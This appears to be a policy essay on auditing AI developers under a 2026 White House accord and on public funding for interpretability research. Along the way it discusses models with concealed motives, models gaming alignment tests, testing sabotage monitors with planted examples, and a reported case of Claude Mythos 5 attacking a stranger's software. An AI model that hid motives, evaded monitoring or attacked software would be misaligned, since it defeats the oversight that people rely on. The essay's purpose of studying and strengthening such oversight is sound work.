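On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

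The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

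| Question | Answer in the published commitments |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company |
| Who pays? | Not specified, so presumably the company |
| What must the auditor be allowed to see? | Not specified |
| When must the audit be finished? | No date |
| What happens if a company fails to comply? | No penalty |

On paper, this is weaker than the Common Criteria, which at least had licensed laboratories and written requirements. A company could keep its promise by hiring a compliance firm to check whether it has the right policies and committees. Schellman already certifies companies against an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate can be useful, but the assessor may not need to examine a model to issue it. Schellman sells these audits, so its chief executive has an interest in how much they are thought to achieve.

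Anthropic may already have met the auditor deadline. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Its evaluators may work separately from the people who sell Claude to clients, but Andersen got into trouble by mixing auditing with other business.

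The accord is more likely to change practices at other companies. Brundage and colleagues describe xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Meta as less consistent than Anthropic and OpenAI in using outside evaluators. Where everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, even a basic audit at such a company could be worth more than another audit of Anthropic.

A voluntary promise may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with TRUSTe. But these promises are worded so loosely that a company would clearly break this one only if it hired nobody. The SAFE AI Act would go much further by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

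### What an auditor can verify now

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science cannot yet support. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them.

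Anthropic's auditing games show how little a clean result can mean. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a well-concealed motive, and an audit would find it 15 per cent of the time, which is about the best rate in the recent game. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a motive is:

(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95) ≈ 4.3 per cent

The audit has barely changed the estimated chance that the model has a hidden motive. If it could find such a motive 90 per cent of the time, a clean result would lower that chance to about 0.5 per cent. An auditor who certifies today that a model has no hidden motives is therefore giving an assurance that nobody can yet support. Even the best independence rules would not help, because they remove the auditor's reasons to mislead people but don't make it better at finding hidden motives.

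Auditors at AAL-2 could check narrower claims. They could repeat a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the results match, compare the model they examined with the one the developer sells, read the records of the decision to release it, and ask staff whether anyone had objected. Much of this is ordinary auditing of the kind accountants do.

An auditor can also measure how well some safeguards work, such as Anthropic's automated monitoring of its AI agents, without understanding the model. The auditor could secretly add 100 examples of sabotage to the transcripts under review and count how many the system flagged. If it flagged 90, its true detection rate for sabotage of that kind would probably be between about 83 and 94 per cent. The result would not cover kinds of sabotage the auditor had not thought of, but a customer could compare it with another developer's result.

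The most useful thing for an auditor to check may be whether the developer has tried to understand its model. An auditor with access to internal records could see which warnings the company investigated, which studies it stopped and why, and whether it kept the training records that investigators would need after an accident. These checks don't require a mature science of interpretability, and they would make it harder for the developer to plead ignorance, because the auditor could report that it had chosen not to investigate. The auditor would need to give credit for honest investigations that found nothing, since audits that only lead to penalties for the problems uncovered can push firms to make their algorithms more obscure.

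Somebody would have to check the auditors too, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body like the one that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. When auditors looked for hidden motives in a model, the body could not check their work by repeating a measurement, but it could occasionally give them a model with a planted fault, as in the auditing games, without revealing which model it was. An auditor that regularly missed faults its competitors found would lose its accreditation. The body could then assign the remaining auditors to developers at random, even if only a few were left, provided the developers had agreed in advance to let any of them in.

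## What should public money pay for?

Testing auditors with planted faults would require a steady supply of altered models. Once an altered model has been used as a test, its maker can publish it for any developer, auditor or student to practise on. A company that paid for the collection would get only a small part of the benefit, so it makes sense for a government to fund it.

### What the market leaves out

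Published interpretability methods, free tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are public goods. In the earlier example of ten developers, each hoped the others would pay for shared methods, so together they spent too little. Liability would not correct this, because those developers already bore all the losses themselves.

Training researchers is a slightly different case, because a researcher can work for only one employer at a time and employers pay for the skill. But a company that spends two years teaching someone interpretability may lose them to a competitor soon afterward, so companies would rather hire trained people than train them. Public money for doctoral students helps provide the training that companies are reluctant to fund.

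Examining a firm's unreleased model is mostly that firm's responsibility. The developer controls access to the model, decides whether to retrain it, and may learn little that applies to other firms' models. The public benefits if the work prevents an accident, but that is a reason to make the developer pay for it, as a factory pays for the filter on its chimney. If taxpayers paid, the developers with the riskiest models would receive the most help. A government may still want independent examiners of its own, and it can recover their cost through a levy on developers.

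### After Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections to a large share of websites. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, yet the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time programmer.

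OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* describes a rush of donations after Heartbleed that seemed unlikely to last, followed by a more durable fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Nineteen companies initially committed almost $4 million to the fund, and eWeek (2015) put the commitments at roughly $5.5 million over three years. Split among 19 companies, that is less than $100,000 each per year.

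This small sum did a lot for OpenSSL. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* reports that the initiative began paying two of the main maintainers and arranged the team's first meeting in 15 years. Programmers also examined the code more closely and found other flaws.

The initiative's work also continued under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation set up in 2020. But security problems in other neglected projects still caught companies by surprise. In December 2021 a severe flaw in Log4j, a tool maintained by volunteers, exposed businesses around the world to attack. In 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ Utils by chance. Someone had hidden it there after winning the trust of the project's one overworked maintainer.

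Companies therefore provided money after the accident, first to the project that had caused it. AI companies might well wait for a disaster too, then pay for the research that would have prevented it. Public funding can start earlier, though officials have to guess which neglected work will matter.

### A catalogue with one paying customer

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so a company can tell whether its scanner, its supplier and a new patch all refer to the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the catalogue since 1999, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. Anyone can use it for free.

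In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire with no renewal in place. CISA funded another 11 months at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. The programme's annual budget is not public, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. In a roadmap, CISA called privatisation "not the answer" and said the data must stay free, according to CPO Magazine. In January 2026 the programme's board heard that funding would not run out in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract. Its sources say the catalogue used to compete for leftover money and now has a protected line in CISA's budget. But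 MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a member of the programme's own board.

A law might protect the programme better than a secret contract. In June, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). But by August, officials were warning Congress against rules that would stop the programme adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

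The scare also led others to prepare alternatives. Some of the programme's supporters created a CVE Foundation to look for other ways of running it, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own system for identifying flaws. These alternatives make the world less dependent on one government contract, but a shared numbering system becomes less useful if the same flaw has several numbers.

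The catalogue's funding is secure, but its quality is still in question. It gained more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, partly because AI finds flaws faster, and CISA published a plan to improve the entries' quality. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), one expert said that a growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Another said CISA could already measure many of the plan's possible indicators of success but does not publish them.

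A government that pays for interpretability tools would face the same two problems. Gemma Scope 2 will be much less useful once people stop using the Gemma 3 models it was built for, so somebody has to keep paying for new versions. The funder also needs to publish some measure of whether the tools help.

### Prizes for finding flaws

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which offered prizes for systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts the prize fund at $30.5 million. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where each received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for using language models.

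The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs and scored the systems on proving the flaws existed and patching them. A working patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, because a patch saves a programmer more work (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Later submissions earned fewer points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

In August 2025 the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They found 86 per cent of the flaws, compared with 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the average cost at about $152 per task and says the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Woeste counts 27 such issues, some of which turned out not to matter for security. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and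 $1.5 million.

The $152 covers running the systems, not building them. Dividing the whole prize fund by the 72 flaws DARPA counted, both planted and real, gives more than $420,000 per flaw, so the programme was good value only if people kept using the systems.

All seven teams released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that over half a year later the systems were still largely unusable outside the original teams. They depended on a cloud set-up that the competition's organisers had shut down after the final. Four other teams had released local versions or instructions, but the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues built a common platform that runs on ordinary computers, moved the winning system to it, and found ten new flaws in eight projects.

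OpenSSF took on that platform in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Woeste reports that Team Atlanta, the winner, has since used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and the projects' maintainers have patched 36 of them. The prizes produced useful tools, but only after other people had made them run elsewhere. DARPA had set aside $1.4 million for putting the technology into real software, equal to less than 5 per cent of the prize fund.

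Zhang and colleagues also found that automatic tests can pass bad repairs. They ran two general AI patching tools on the same planted flaws and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38 per cent of one tool's patches and 46 per cent of the other's. Some patches stopped the program from crashing without fixing the cause. A prize for removing bad behaviour from a language model would invite entries that similarly suppress the behaviour without fixing its cause. Asking entrants to name a planted motive would be safer, since the organisers know the answer.

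### What governments spend on interpretability

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, AI control (limiting the damage a misbehaving model can do) and resistance to attack, working with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA (2026) describes a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies. The programme, called AI Forge, launched on 1 June, ten months after the plan, with a report on research challenges and a request for information on what university researchers could do.

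| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (United States) | Total unclear; $750,000 to $3 million per project, according to a grant-advice blog | University research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (United States) | $9 million from the NSF, announced in 2024 | Shared computing for studying models' internals |
| Alignment Project (led by the UK AI Security Institute) | £27 million by February 2026, partly from companies | Grants and computing for alignment research, including interpretability |
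| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | AI safety research of many kinds |

Griffin's (2026) post *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* is the source for AI Forge's project sizes and its 15 research challenges. One project for each challenge would cost between $11 million and $45 million. The Alignment Project began with £15 million in July 2025 and had chosen its first 60 projects by February 2026. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so its funding isn't purely public. Interpretability is only one of its subjects, so the table's total is not a measure of spending on interpretability.

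Even so, the Alignment Project's entire fund of about $36 million would pay for only nine days of the computing that Anthropic's safety work uses, according to the estimate above.

### Who carries the risk?

The Federation of American Scientists recommends several ways to pay for interpretability research, including grants, prizes, tax credits and advance purchase commitments. These methods differ in who loses money when the research fails and in what the government has to measure.

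| Tool | Who bears the risk of failure | How the government judges success |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The government | Experts assess the plan beforehand and the results afterwards |
| Prize | The entrants, unless the organiser covers their costs | A scored test |
| Tax credit | The firm and the government share it | It usually checks only what the firm spent |
| Advance purchase commitment | The developer of the tool | Whether the tool meets a specification |
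| Shared computing | The government for the machines, researchers for their time | How much researchers use it and what they find |

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that does not exist yet. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies knew how to make such vaccines, and the buyers could specify what they wanted.

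Interpretability is less predictable. Suppose a government promises to buy a tool that finds hidden motives in 60 per cent of unfamiliar test models, four times the best rate in Anthropic's recent game. If a team thinks it has a one-in-five chance of success and would need $15 million to try, the government must promise at least $75 million to make the attempt worthwhile. Even then, a small laboratory could not risk the $15 million. DARPA took on much of this risk in its competition by paying each finalist $2 million after the semifinal and giving them free computing.

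Tax credits let companies, which know their models best, choose the research. But a company can claim a credit by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety research. Grants suit basic questions for which nobody can yet write a specification or a fair test. They also allow for projects that fail, which is useful in a field where a leading team dropped its main method after disappointing results.

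Tsoy finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, while fines and audits raise safety but reduce profits. But somebody has to pay for the subsidies. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies in the market, which seems fair when they are the main users of the research.

### Would firms have paid anyway?

Public money may replace private money. In the example of the ten developers, suppose a government gives $20 million to shared research. The developers still want a total of $21.6 million, so they cut their own spending to $1.6 million and the total stays the same. The government could reach the best total of $90 million only by paying for all of it.

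That could still be worthwhile, because research spending and accident losses together would fall from $337.8 million to $190 million. If each dollar raised in tax costs the economy $1.30, the best programme shrinks to about $78 million and the gain falls from $148 million to about $123 million.

For a small programme, paying a share of each project's cost works better than a flat grant. If the government covers half, each dollar of research costs the developers 50 cents, and total spending rises to $34.7 million. The government's $17.4 million adds $13.1 million of research, while a flat grant of the same size would add none.

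Real companies don't respond as exactly as the developers in the example. The economist Sabrina Howell studied small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants, comparing those ranked just above the cut-off with those just below. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent, so public money attracted private money. Later grants of about $1 million had little effect. These firms were start-ups short of cash, and a company as large as Google may behave more like the developers in the example.

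Governments can reduce the problem by paying for work that companies don't much want to do. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme by arguing that important national security problems get little attention because they have no immediate commercial use. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy institute, wanted the government to add subjects that industry neglects, such as how several AI systems behave together. Public money would also be well spent on checking companies' published findings, because no company is keen to fund the checks and every customer could use the results.

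### Researchers without the best models

A grant doesn't help an academic much if the model worth studying belongs to a company that won't show its internals. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI had invented them and had the best ones, but researchers concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because its weights were public and OpenAI's were not.

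Open-weight models suit much of the work. Researchers can develop a method on one, teach students with it, and publish everything so that others can check their results. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. But a method that works on one model may fail on another, and researchers cannot learn from studying DeepSeek why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software. Open-weight models also rarely come with training records.

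The National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers study a model without having a copy of it. They write a short program that reads or changes the model's activations and send it to the computers where the model is running. The program runs there and returns the results, but the weights stay on those computers. The model's owner can monitor what researchers do and limit how much they download. Universities also don't have to buy the hardware or move huge amounts of data.

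David Bau, who runs the Fabric, thinks it deserves more funding. Its protection matters most for closed models, since developers of open models have already published their weights. The main difficulty is that the owners of closed models have the least reason to join. Bau and colleagues want the government to set a common standard for this kind of access, but a standard alone would not require any company to offer it.

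Under a private agreement, the METR team inside Anthropic sees far more than any academic could through a shared computer system. But such agreements suit a few trusted people, so a student with an unusual idea is unlikely to be included, and the company can redact what participants publish.

Governments could offer research subsidies or cheap public computing to companies that agree to put a model on a shared system for outside researchers. Retired models might be the easiest to obtain, since they would reveal less to competitors than current ones. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, so it would have retired models to offer. If a company also shared the training records, researchers could investigate faults that arose naturally in a product millions of people had used.
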